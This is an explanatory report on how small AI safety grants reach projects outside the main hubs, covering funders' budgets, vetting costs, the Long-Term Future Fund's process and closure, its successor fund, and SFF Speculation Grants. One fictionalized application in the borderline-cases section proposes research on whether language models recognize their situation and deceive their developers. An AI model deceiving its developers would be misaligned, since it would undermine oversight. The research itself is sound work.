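# Small Grants and Regranting for AI Safety Projects Outside the Bay Area and London

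## Why small projects outside the hubs depend on small grants

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and education that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Most of its organizations, funders and staff are in two hubs: the San Francisco Bay Area, and London together with Oxford and Cambridge. A non-hub project is one whose people live and work mainly elsewhere, regardless of its funder's nationality.

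Such a project is typically small and new. It may be a handful of researchers sharing a room at a university, a course that teaches local students the basics over a few weeks, or one person who wants to spend six months on a research question instead of a job. It rarely has a fundraiser and often has no legal entity. Its first grant pays for modest things. Matt Brooks and Melissa Samworth run grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects that need money, and *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, Samworth and colleagues, 2026) gives conference travel, computing credits and a few months of living costs as examples. A local group also needs a room and perhaps a part-time organizer. Here, a small grant means one below about $150,000, usually to an individual, a new group or a pilot.

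### How the money reaches a project

An open application is a form that anyone may submit without an invitation or introduction. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who decides which projects receive it. In 2025 Manifund, an online funding platform, gave each of its regrantors a budget of $100,000 or more and said their grants to early-stage projects were usually $5,000 to $50,000. A regrantor can approach a promising person and offer money, whereas most funds wait for applications.

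Many new projects also need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status, accounts for the money, and lets the project draw on it to pay its bills. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, will give its earliest funding to founders who have no legal entity. For the next stage, it expects them to have one, be ready to set one up, or work through a U.S. sponsor, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on its program for new organizations.

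A first grant can start something large. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a research organization that began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) that received a $160 million grant from Coefficient. The example doesn't show how often first grants succeed, because Manifund chose it while raising money for its own program and the $160 million went to Resolution, a larger organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

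### The funders in late 2026

Total funding for AI safety is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. Much of the growth comes from larger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

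The table shows the main funders as of November 1, 2026. The figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), except those for the smallest Longview and Manifund grants, which come from Manifund's 2025 post on regranting. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Smallest usual grant | May anyone apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
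| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | $200,000 for a new organization; smallest on record $12,000 | To certain calls |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | – | $200M | about $200,000 | No call open |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | – | up to $100M | $100,000 | By email; most get no answer |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | $100M | – | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | – | Yes |
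| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | – | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000 | 17 | $11M | $100 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | about $10M | – | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | $5,000 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (2025: its predecessor) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | $10,000 | Yes |

Many of these numbers are estimates, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. The Macroscopic figure is also too high for AI safety alone, because Macroscopic Ventures counts grants and investments together and includes animal welfare. Expected giving in 2026 comes to about $1.85 billion, including the three funders that the table leaves out (the OpenAI Foundation, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences). Even with the flaws in these figures, the six funders with a general application clearly account for a small share. They expect to give about $142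 million, less than 8% of the total. BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which exist mainly for individuals and young projects, account for $33 million, less than 2% of the total.

A new group in Nairobi or Warsaw has few ways to get any of the other 92%. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and in 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it expected to identify most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. Manifund wrote in 2025 that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, rarely considers grants under $200,000. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, accepts emails but does not respond to most proposals. Astralis has the most explicit interest of the large funders in work far from the hubs. Its priorities include AI safety capacity in Asia, and it has funded the Singapore AI Safety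 Hub, but it takes no unsolicited requests. In its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to more than 15 recipients, roughly $2 million each, which is more than a reading group or a single researcher can use.

Coefficient still takes applications for capacity building, a category that covers training programs, local groups and coworking spaces, and it promises decisions within three months. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a University of Washington notice, describes a rolling call for programs and events that includes courses, workshops and retreats for people at any career stage. But the AI governance *Request for Proposals*, which typically paid $200,000 to $2 million a year, closed after its January 2026 deadline. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its program for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Project Tailwind, the program for founders that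 Coefficient launched the same month, starts at $200,000, and Coefficient does not expect to answer every submission.

Large funders also reach small projects by giving a large sum to an intermediary, which divides it into small grants, as in the handover to BlueDot. The 2% above therefore understates how much large funders contribute to small grants, but there are still few people who can approve a small grant for a stranger.

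### What it costs to check a small grant

Large funders have a sound economic reason for this, because the work of checking an applicant depends only weakly on the size of the request. Even for a small grant, someone has to read the proposal, speak to the applicant, ask others about the person's past work, write up the case and get it approved. At Coefficient Giving, staff then formally recommend the grant to a separate paying body, which does its own legal due diligence (a check that the recipient is genuine and may lawfully receive the money). Small grants also put the funder's reputation at risk. One reason for due diligence given in the Stanford Social Innovation Review is that it prevents embarrassing incidents that could bring scrutiny from the press or the tax authorities, and a fraud over $20,000 can embarrass a foundation too.

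The following illustration uses assumed hours and an assumed cost of $100 per hour of staff time. No funder has published these figures.

| | $20,000 grant | $500,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the proposal, talking to the applicant | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| References and past work | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Written case and approval | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Legal check and payment | 8 hours | 10 hours |
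| Total | 25 hours | 40 hours |
| Cost of staff time | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Cost as a share of the grant | 12.5% | 0.8% |

The time that small grants take from grantmakers is a bigger problem than the wage bill. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new AI grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Assuming a working year of 1,800 hours, $30 million is about $16,700 an hour. The 25 hours in the left-hand column could therefore have moved about $417,000 elsewhere, some 20 times the value of the grant. One person would need about 16 months to give away $30 million in grants of $500,000, and about 21 years to give it away in 1,500 grants of $20,000.

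This calculation overstates the loss somewhat. The other $417,000 can still be granted later, and Muehlhauser describes unspent millions sitting in an account for another year. The calculation also uses the average value of a grantmaker's hour, but the last hour is worth less than the average if, as is presumably the case, grantmakers handle the best large grants first. Still, by the same arithmetic, a $20,000 grant has to do far more good per dollar than a large one before a busy funder should look at it, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work.

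Muehlhauser's readers questioned whether the checking has to take so long. One, a former temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pointed out that such evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time study, and asked why Coefficient could not do the same. Another asked why it did not lower its standard of rigor before hiring more people. Muehlhauser replied that most of the new staff time would go into strategy and into finding founders for organizations that do not yet exist, which takes much more time per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient had already closed one open call to free staff for that work. The shortage therefore comes partly from a choice about how grantmakers spend their time. That choice does not necessarily favor insiders, since Muehlhauser also reports that much of the success in finding founders came from people outside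 the team's immediate networks. But those people went on to build large grantees, and the search is not meant for a study group that needs $8,000.

Coefficient supports work outside the United States but warns that foreign recipients can wait longer or face additional requirements, depending on the country. This applies to London too, so the burden does not fall only on projects outside the hubs. It is heaviest for the smallest and newest of those projects, because an extra ten hours of legal work matters little on a grant of $2 million and a great deal on one of $10,000. The pattern is familiar in general philanthropy. A grantmaker writing for Africa Grantmakers' *What's the Matter with Small Grants?* reported that strengthening local organizations often takes two or three times as long as a normal grant, though that figure includes help after the money arrives, such as setting up financial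 controls. Neill (2020), in *46% of grants cost more than they're worth*, added the estimated staff costs of 29 British foundations to the applicants' own costs. He was right to count both, but his method was rough (he assumed, for instance, that every volunteer works one day a week), so his percentage deserves little weight.

Giving the money to an intermediary shifts the work of evaluating applicants but doesn't remove it. FAR.AI, a research organization, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make grants to academics and independent researchers. On its *Grantmaking* page, it limited the program to people nominated by established experts because it had limited capacity to evaluate applicants. Nominations reduce that work because the nominator already knows the person, but they exclude researchers who don't know an established expert.

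### Three questions for every program

To keep the cost of making small grants reasonable, a program has to spend fewer hours on each one. It can let someone who already knows the applicant decide, review applications less closely and accept more failures, or divide the reviewing among many part-time evaluators. For an unknown applicant in a distant city, these methods differ greatly in how the program learns that the applicant exists, how it checks a stranger, and how much and how quickly it pays.

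A program's dealflow is the stream of possible grants that reaches it through applications, contacts and searching. Brooks and Samworth's team observes that most opportunities in AI safety are shared within insider networks, through private emails and chat channels. The team had an interest in saying so, because it was promoting a public database as the remedy, but the large funders' own accounts of how they find grants also suggest this. An open application form widens the dealflow, but a program can accept applications from anyone and still fund mainly networked applicants, meaning people already known to the decision-maker or to someone the decision-maker trusts.

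Funders find it hardest to assess applicants they don't know when those applicants have little track record. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, which settles most doubts about his ability in advance. A graduate student with an unpublished draft has to offer other evidence, such as a work sample, a small trial project or a referee whom the funder has never met.

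Fast funding decisions matter more to small projects than to large ones because small projects have no reserves. Brooks, Samworth and colleagues describe a project that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter; a decision that takes three months would arrive as the quarter ends.

Funders and commentators most often quote a program's mean grant, the total divided by the number of grants, which can badly mislead applicants. If a fund makes nine grants of $10,000 and one of $410,000, the mean is $50,000, but nobody received close to that amount. The median, the middle amount when the grants are ordered by size, is $10,000, which is what most recipients got.

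BlueDot's grants show the same effect in real figures. By November 1, 2026, Manifund counted 1,181 small "rapid" grants totaling $3.50 million and 95 larger career grants totaling $5.65 million. The mean across all 1,276 is about $7,200, but the career grants, 7% of the number, took 62% of the money, and the mean rapid grant was only about $3,000. These totals don't give BlueDot's median, but they do limit how high it can be. At least 638 grants must be at or above the median, and at most 95 of those can be career grants, so at least 543 are rapid grants. Because all rapid grants together total $3.50 million, the median cannot be above roughly $6,440, and it is probably well below that.

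The average is even more distorted for large funders. Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 averaged $1.76 million. One more grant the size of Resolution's would raise the average to $2.44 million but barely change the median. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a university notice about Coefficient's capacity-building program, puts the program's average grant at around $300,000. An organizer who wants $15,000 for weekly meetups might conclude from this that the program is not meant for such requests, although it lists regular meetups as a category.

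## The Long-Term Future Fund and the Transformative AI Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. It was one of the EA Funds, which now belong to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. A handful of managers chose which projects to fund with donors' money. The LTFF could fund anything that might improve the long-term future, including work on engineered pandemics, but in its last years most of the money went to AI safety. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each.

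The fund's main attraction for people without contacts was its open application form. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) called the fund the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker. She became the fund's chair in February 2021 and announced in August 2023 that she was stepping down.

### From the form to the payment

Until 2021 the fund took applications in three rounds a year and received about 50 in each. Bergal pushed for it to accept applications at any time. She thought the change greatly increased the fund's impact, because it brought in good projects that other funders couldn't support.

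The managers first desk-rejected applications that plainly did not fit, such as a request from a homelessness shelter. *May 2023 to March 2024*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, reports 825 applications, of which the managers desk-rejected 153.

The chair assigned each remaining application to one manager, the primary investigator. That manager read the proposal, sometimes spoke to the applicant, and asked referees or outside specialists for their opinion. Managers rated applications numerically and compared the ratings with a funding bar, which was higher when money was short. By 2023 most applications had only one reader besides the chair, and the chair gave a second opinion.

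When several managers disagreed about an application, they voted. Zhang and colleagues describe a vote on $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The primary investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers studied it in detail and doubted that it met the fund's standard, partly because the group was spread across some 15 projects. The grant passed. The managers generally leaned toward funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought strong individual enthusiasm was a better way than mild consensus to find the few projects that turn out to matter a great deal.

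In principle, this rule helps an unknown applicant, who needs to win over one manager rather than a majority, but only if several managers read the application. With one reader and a busy chair, most applicants had a single chance of finding a manager who was enthusiastic about their project.

After approval, applicants supplied documents for due diligence, which operations staff checked before making the payment. Some money went directly to individuals. Other grantees used a fiscal sponsor, as Alignment Ecosystem Development did with a charity called Ashgro. Approval did not always lead to payment. In the 11 months to March 2024, the managers approved 159 applications and EA Funds paid 141 grants.

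### How managers judged applicants they did not know

Most managers had other jobs and gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week, possibly less by 2023. The fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023. If nine managers, the number who signed the 2024 payout report, had shared this work, they would have had between 1.6 and 5.3 hours for each application. They could save time on obvious rejections and use it on stronger applications, but few applicants they didn't know could have received close to the 17 hours that the earlier illustration allowed for a $20,000 grant before the legal check.

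Managers therefore relied heavily on evidence that other people had already produced. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, explained their reasons for many individual grants, and several concern people whom the responsible manager did not know well:

- Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Oliver Habryka, the manager, had little information about Eziz but thought highly of Wentworth's research.
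- Anson Ho, a recent physics graduate, was new to AI strategy research and received $4,800 for a project with a Stanford researcher. The manager, Adam Gleave, cited a first-class degree and a course on AI safety run from Cambridge.
- An anonymous group working on AI safety infrastructure received $44,552, largely because the managers of another of the EA Funds recommended it.
- An applicant using the pseudonym Gurkenglas received $14,125 to build a tool for understanding neural networks. Gleave found the idea speculative but interesting, and was willing to renew the grant if the results were promising.

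The last case is the only one where the published reasoning is based mainly on the proposal. The other three applicants had support from a mentor, a university or another grantmaker.

The largest grant to a newcomer in that report was $250,000 to Kristaps Zilgalvis, who lived in Belgium, for a biology degree at the University of California San Diego, with the aim of reducing biological risks. Bergal relied on a reference from a biosecurity researcher, a conversation with Zilgalvis and a university ranking. She also wrote that the case for funding a degree was stronger the closer the university was to a "key geographic hub", where the student would meet others working on the long-term future. This reasoning supports helping promising people move toward a hub, but does little for people who want to run projects where they already live.

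Specialist advice could partly make up for a fund manager's lack of expertise. For a $17,000 biosecurity grant, Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the reasoning with a second researcher outside academia. With their advice, he judged that the grant might be the fund's best in biosecurity that year. But he also counted the applicant's good connections in the grant's favor, because a lack of them would have been a major concern in research on threats.

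Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, wrote in a comment on Bergal's post that managers had little time or training, so they relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. As a result, she wrote, known applicants were much more likely to receive funding, and the fund was much less likely to find promising candidates from outside the effective altruism and rationalist communities. Kagan had no evident reason to exaggerate, but she gave no figures, and neither she nor Bergal compared the success rates of known and unknown applicants of similar quality.

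Applicants outside the hubs could get funding. The 2023–24 grants that Zhang and colleagues list include $61,460 for a pilot training program in Manila, $12,000 for research and local organizing in South Africa, $33,000 for teaching and a workshop at the University of Hong Kong, and $40,000 for a research group in Israel. The list does not show how well the managers already knew these recipients. At least a dozen of the listed grants were for work during or after MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with established mentors in Berkeley. The managers also used MATS graduates as a benchmark, funding a master's student at Stanford partly because they preferred him to the weakest MATS graduates they would fund. Researchers who had not attended such a program competed with people whose mentors could vouch for months of their work.

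### Grant sizes and the odds of success

The fund's acceptance rate changed several times. The table combines data from the payout reports, including *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, with Bergal's figures for 2020 and Manifund's count of public grants in 2025. Each mean is the total divided by the number of grants.

| Period | Accepted, excluding desk rejections | Accepted, including desk rejections | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
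|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 16% | 34 | $1.3M | $38,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | 54% | – | 34 | $2.1M | $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% | 327 | $12.2M | $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% | 141 | $5.4M | $38,000 |
| 2025 (public grants only) | – | – | 20 | $1.2M | $60,000 |

An applicant's chances roughly halved between 2022 and 2024, but they had been unusually high before the drop. In 2020 the managers funded 34 of 211 applications, a slightly lower share than in 2023–24.

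Much of the later fall was due to a lack of money. The managers raised their bar at the end of 2022, when funding for the whole field shrank after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors. They raised it several more times as the fund itself ran short of cash, and the bar peaked around September 2023. By the spring of 2024 it was back to roughly its level of early 2023. An application that failed in September 2023 might therefore have succeeded a year earlier.

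These percentages combine strangers with previous grantees and friends of the managers, so they don't show a stranger's odds. For example, if half of the applicants had contacts and succeeded 35% of the time, and the other half succeeded 12% of the time, the overall rate would also be about 24%.

The mean is again a poor guide to the typical grant. Among 114 grants that Zhang and colleagues list with amounts, the median is about $28,000. Three grants exceed $150,000, and 33 are below $10,000. The smallest is $500 for a laptop to help the recipient study machine learning at university and AI safety independently.

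### Borderline cases

The managers published several lists of fictionalized applications to show donors what extra money would fund. One list from the Long-Term Future Fund describes nine projects that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected in the preceding six months. The requests ranged from $6,000 to $175,000.

The cheapest is a part-time project to replace parts of a language model with short, readable programs. The applicant works full-time in industry and wants $6,000 to fund weekend work. They have published in major machine learning venues and built open-source tools for the same kind of research.

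Another applicant wants $60,000 for six months of independent research on whether language models can recognize their situation and deceive their developers. This person has published in major venues and expanded a volunteering program from 20 to more than 150 people.

The third case is the most similar to the projects this report covers. A group in Southeast Asia asks for $50,000 to cover a year of events, teaching and outreach. It has grown from 20 to more than 250 active participants and held 10 technical workshops, and 45% of the people it contacts stay involved. The managers warned readers that all proper nouns in the list are invented. The real group may therefore have been elsewhere, so the case is some evidence of how the managers treated local groups in general, but not of how they treated those in Southeast Asia.

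The managers did not disclose which of the nine they accepted or what the others lacked, but all nine applicants already had a substantial record. A first-time organizer with a good plan and no members, or a student with a good question and no papers, would have looked weaker than any of them and presumably fell below the line for a request of this size. Such applicants lacked evidence that a manager could check quickly. A manager can easily verify publications in a known venue from anywhere, but can't easily verify the quality of a local group's 250 participants without knowing the organizer or someone who has attended the events.

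Applicants could get around this by asking for less money. The nine projects were all close to the same bar, so the managers must have expected a $50,000 project to do roughly eight times as much good as a $6,000 one. Joshua Clymer had never done a technical AI safety project when he asked for $1,500 to rent computing power. The managers liked the idea and considered the grant cheap, and Clymer later published a paper and a benchmark. An unknown applicant could use a small first grant to build the record needed for a larger application, if the fund answered in time.

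### Slow answers and a shrinking fund

From January 2022 to April 2023 the median response time was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, a figure Bergal called unstable, so most applicants heard within about a month while a minority waited far longer. Bergal took a fair share of the blame but attributed the delays mainly to the fund's structure. People with other jobs had to track hundreds of separate deadlines, new managers needed help, and decisions piled up with the chair. She changed the application form to warn that the fund might miss an applicant's deadline, and advised people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere as well.

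In mid-2023 the managers also put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared their bar, because they were unsure how much money they would raise, so an applicant could clear the bar and still not get a grant that season.

A longer interruption followed in 2025. EA Funds and CEA had both been projects of Effective Ventures, a charity that was winding down, and they decided to leave it as one organization. On May 5, in *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June*, Nicole S and Caleb Parikh (2025) announced that no grants would be processed in June and July. Applicants had four days' notice, and anyone who applied after May 9 would wait until at least August 1. In the discussion under *EA Funds grantmaking pause*, Nicole S explained that managers would keep evaluating applications during the pause, but due diligence and payments would stop.

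When the pause ended, EA Funds told applicants in a notice headed *Evaluation Process Update* that the LTFF was giving priority to U.S. nonprofits with 501(c)(3) status (the usual tax status of an American charity) and to charities registered in the UK. Everyone else, including individuals, could still apply but should allow extra time. The same page still advertised grants "usually granted within 21 days". The rule favored projects backed by a British or American charity, though it did not mention the Bay Area or London. A new group in Nairobi, for example, would have needed a fiscal sponsor to get priority.

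Giving fell sharply in the same year. Manifund puts the fund's grants at around $5–6 million a year through 2024, and at $1.2 million across 20 grants in the public database for 2025. The first figure is a rough guide, since the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported about $10 million for 2022 and the fund gave far less before 2021. The public database is also incomplete because some grantees ask for privacy and EA Funds adds some grants months late. On November 1, the database showed $0.69 million for 2026, while EA Funds' payout chart showed $1.52 million. If the 2025 figure were too low by the same proportion, the true total would be about $2.6 million, still only about half the earlier level.

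The two-month pause cannot by itself explain a fall of that size. The managers have not published a full explanation, but their account of the closure suggests they had less and less time and enthusiasm for this kind of grantmaking.

### Why the managers closed the fund

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead, gave his own reasons for closing the fund and noted that other managers might disagree with some of them. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programs for career changes, research, policy and local groups, so closing the fund would leave applicants with more alternatives than it once would have.

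He also thought that he and his colleagues had better uses for their time. The fund had depended on people who spent most of their week running organizations or doing research, on the theory that this work gave them better judgment than full-time grantmaking would. But these people also had the most attractive alternatives to working on the fund. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform.

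Parikh's third reason was the legal burden. Most LTFF grants suited CEA well, but many of those that excited him most were legally complex or put CEA's reputation at risk. His examples were grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself limiting his search to grants CEA could easily handle.

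The 2021 payout report contains two early examples of the problem. The managers wanted to give Peter Hartree $60,000 for independent study and a few projects, but referred the grant to a private donor because the public benefit of independent study can be hard to prove. They did the same with $50,000 for Wentworth's research because his open-ended plans might include work a charity could not fund. A charity that pays an individual has to establish for itself that the money serves a charitable purpose, whereas when it supports another charity it can rely partly on the recipient's legal purposes and accounts.

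The successor is also part of CEA and also intends to fund individuals, so it faces the same legal duties, although its staff may be more willing to do the work. Parikh called the arrangement reasonable for CEA, but he no longer wanted to work under it. He was too optimistic in describing this as a matter of preference and not a problem that the successor would inherit. He acknowledges in a footnote that EA Funds and CEA are trying to improve the process.

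People without an organization are therefore still eligible, but they should expect more questions and a longer wait than a registered charity would. They can make approval easier by defining a specific project, stating its public benefit, and arranging a fiscal sponsor before they apply. A sponsor adds a fee and more checks, so using one makes more sense for a year-long program than for a $2,000 trip.

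The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million for the new fund. They promised a decision to everyone with a live application and said they might pass promising applications to the new team if the applicants had agreed to sharing.

### The Transformative AI Fund

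EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in August 2026. It gave the fund a new name because Parikh thought that the LTFF's record reflected the judgment of particular people and that their successors should earn their own reputation.

Lowe Lundin runs TAIF full-time. He previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, the foundation that funded the Singapore AI Safety Hub, and co-founded Impact Academy, now called SteadRise. EA Funds advertised for a full-time associate to work with him, mostly on grants. Parikh is an adviser.

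TAIF accepts applications at any time from individuals, new organizations, and existing organizations with a new project. It mainly funds technical AI safety, AI governance, and work that supports them, such as training and forecasting. It will consider a few grants on other questions, including whether AI systems might be sentient, but it excludes biosecurity and nuclear risk unless the project also concerns AI.

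EA Funds expects grants to typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. Its *Transformative AI Fund* has a usual range that starts at $10,000. This is not a formal minimum, but 33 of the 114 LTFF grants mentioned above were for less than $10,000. Another program may better suit someone who needs $1,500 for computing or $5,000 for a series of meetups.

For applicants the fund doesn't know, the most important part of the launch announcement is its case for an open application form. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of TAIF's best grants to go to projects its staff would not have thought to request, whereas many funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it. EA Funds gives $25,000 as an example of a first grant that can determine whether a pilot happens, and accepts that most grants will achieve little while a few will achieve enough to justify the rest.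 A funder that tolerates failure can take more chances on people without a record, though nobody can yet tell whether Lundin does so.

The move to full-time staff reverses the LTFF's theory of grantmaking, and former managers disagreed about it well before the closure. Kagan argued in 2023 that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, partly because busy experts fell back on their networks. When another reader in the same discussion asked whether the fund could put less weight on expertise, Bergal answered that weaker evaluators had sometimes wanted to reject projects she thought very good, or had missed a serious drawback in bad ones, so she felt compelled to read the whole application herself. In *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, Zhang, Parikh and Bergal (2023) sought one person with both time and expertise.

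Kagan usually has the better argument for unknown applicants. A manager can often judge a friend's project in an hour, but judging a stranger's requires calls, references and perhaps a work sample, which demand time more than brilliance. Bergal's objection is strongest for unusual technical proposals, because a generalist may not see the merit of an idea from someone who isn't well known and will need outside advisers. Because the team is small, an applicant whose work does not appeal to Lundin also has few other people to persuade.

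TAIF's budget is small for now, though EA Funds is asking donors for more. The seed grant of roughly $1 million would pay for about 23 grants at the LTFF's historical mean of $43,000, or six at $150,000. The $4 million that Manifund expects for 2026 covers both funds, and the LTFF's remaining $3.7 million would account for most of it.

When EA Funds launched TAIF, it promised quick and reliable answers but declined to say how long they would take, and warned that the first few months would be slower. TAIF has since stated a response time of six to eight weeks, though it warns on its application form that responses are currently taking longer than usual. Even the stated time is longer than the LTFF's median of 29 days in 2022–23, when its part-time managers were struggling with a large number of applications. There is no public data on TAIF's actual response times.

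EA Funds said it would publish the first quarterly report, with figures on response times and grants, before the end of 2026. As of November 1, Manifund had found neither a report nor any TAIF grant in the public database. The report was not yet overdue, and the database listed no third-quarter grants from any of the EA Funds, so TAIF may have made grants that were not yet listed.

Donors are in a similar position. Giving What We Can, an organization that advises people on where to donate, recommended the LTFF in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) after finding strong applicants and a "good basic process" for choosing among them. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it declined to extend that recommendation to TAIF, which has a new team and a different scope. It lists TAIF as an option without recommending it, and its page *Effective Altruism Funds* gives early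 2027 as the earliest date for a first evaluation.

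## Speculation Grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organized grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, since 2019. Most of the money goes to reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. SFF now runs one main round a year, and its average grant is well above the limit for a small grant. It also offers Speculation Grants, which any of about 40 people, called Speculators, can approve alone. An unknown applicant therefore has many more potential supporters than at the Long-Term Future Fund, where most applications had one reader and a busy chair.

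Evaluators in the main round later judge what each Speculator funded, and their judgments determine how much that Speculator can give away next. How the main round works therefore matters even to applicants who only want a small grant.

### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF calls the procedure for its main round the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF (2023) described it in the announcement of that year's first round:

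1. For each application, an evaluator (SFF's term is "Recommender") states how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The first $50,000 may keep a project alive, while the fifth $50,000 may add little.
2. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting.
3. The funder states how much good another dollar would do in the hands of each evaluator. Evaluators whom the funder trusts more direct more money.
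4. An algorithm gives the evaluators turns. On each turn, the next portion of an evaluator's money goes to the project where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.
5. The funder makes final adjustments and decides which recommendations to carry out.

The evaluators take turns instead of averaging their scores, so one enthusiastic backer helps a project more than mild approval from everyone. Suppose three evaluators each direct $100,000, and each project can use up to $100,000, with every dollar up to that limit doing equal good. The middle columns show how much good each evaluator thinks a dollar would do at each project.

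| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | $100,000 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | $100,000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | $100,000 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | $0 |

Project D has the highest average but gets nothing, because each evaluator spends their whole budget on a favorite. With larger budgets, the evaluators would fund D after their favorites.

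The 2025 results show the same tendency. SFF (2025) recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two of the twelve evaluators publicly opposed the grant. That year SFF also ran specialist tracks on freedom and fairness, with three evaluators each. For 20 of the 88 listed grants, all the money came from one of these tracks, so at least nine evaluators contributed nothing. They may simply have liked other projects more.

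At SFF, an artificial evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender also allocates some of the money, using the average of everyone's values. In the example, it would fund project D first. It accounted for about 10% of the recommended money in 2025 and 16% in 2026, so broad approval affects funding, but much less than enthusiasm does. Lightspeed Grants used the same software. Oliver Habryka, who helped design it, wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the two programs had distributed more than $100 million with it.

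### One form and many possible approvers

Applicants can submit a single form at any time of year, and SFF treats it as both a request for a Speculation Grant and an application to the next main round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators. Each typically has a budget of $400,000, though the average is about $500,000, and the combined budget is roughly $20 million. SFF names 18 Speculators on its program page and gives email addresses for six of them.

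A Speculator is expected to tell the others about a decision but does not need their agreement. How much this helps an applicant they don't know depends on how many Speculators read the application, and SFF does not require all of them to read every request. If each reader had an independent 3% chance of approving it, 40 readers would give the applicant a 70% chance of a grant, but five readers would give only 14%. The 3% is an assumption, and real Speculators share many opinions, which would lower the 70% figure.

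A Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval, so a lucky applicant could have it in about five weeks. But SFF sets no deadline for a decision. Speculators may wait until two weeks after the main round's application deadline so they can compare all the candidates, and they may still approve grants after that. An applicant who has heard nothing can't tell whether the Speculators have turned the request down or haven't read it yet.

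Speculators seem to make many of their decisions around the main deadline, which in 2026 was April 22. They approved more than $8 million in April and May, according to a reply from SFF's software team to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by one of that year's evaluators. SFF advises people to apply early.

A Speculation Grant is an advance on the main round that a project can keep even if the main-round evaluators recommend a smaller amount. If a project received a Speculation Grant of Y and the evaluators later recommend a total of Z, it gets an additional max(0, Z − Y). In 2025 the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, had a Speculation Grant of $210,000 and a recommended total of $369,000, so the main round added $159,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already been awarded $235,000 when the evaluators recommended $85,000, so the main round added nothing and the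 institute could keep the full $235,000.

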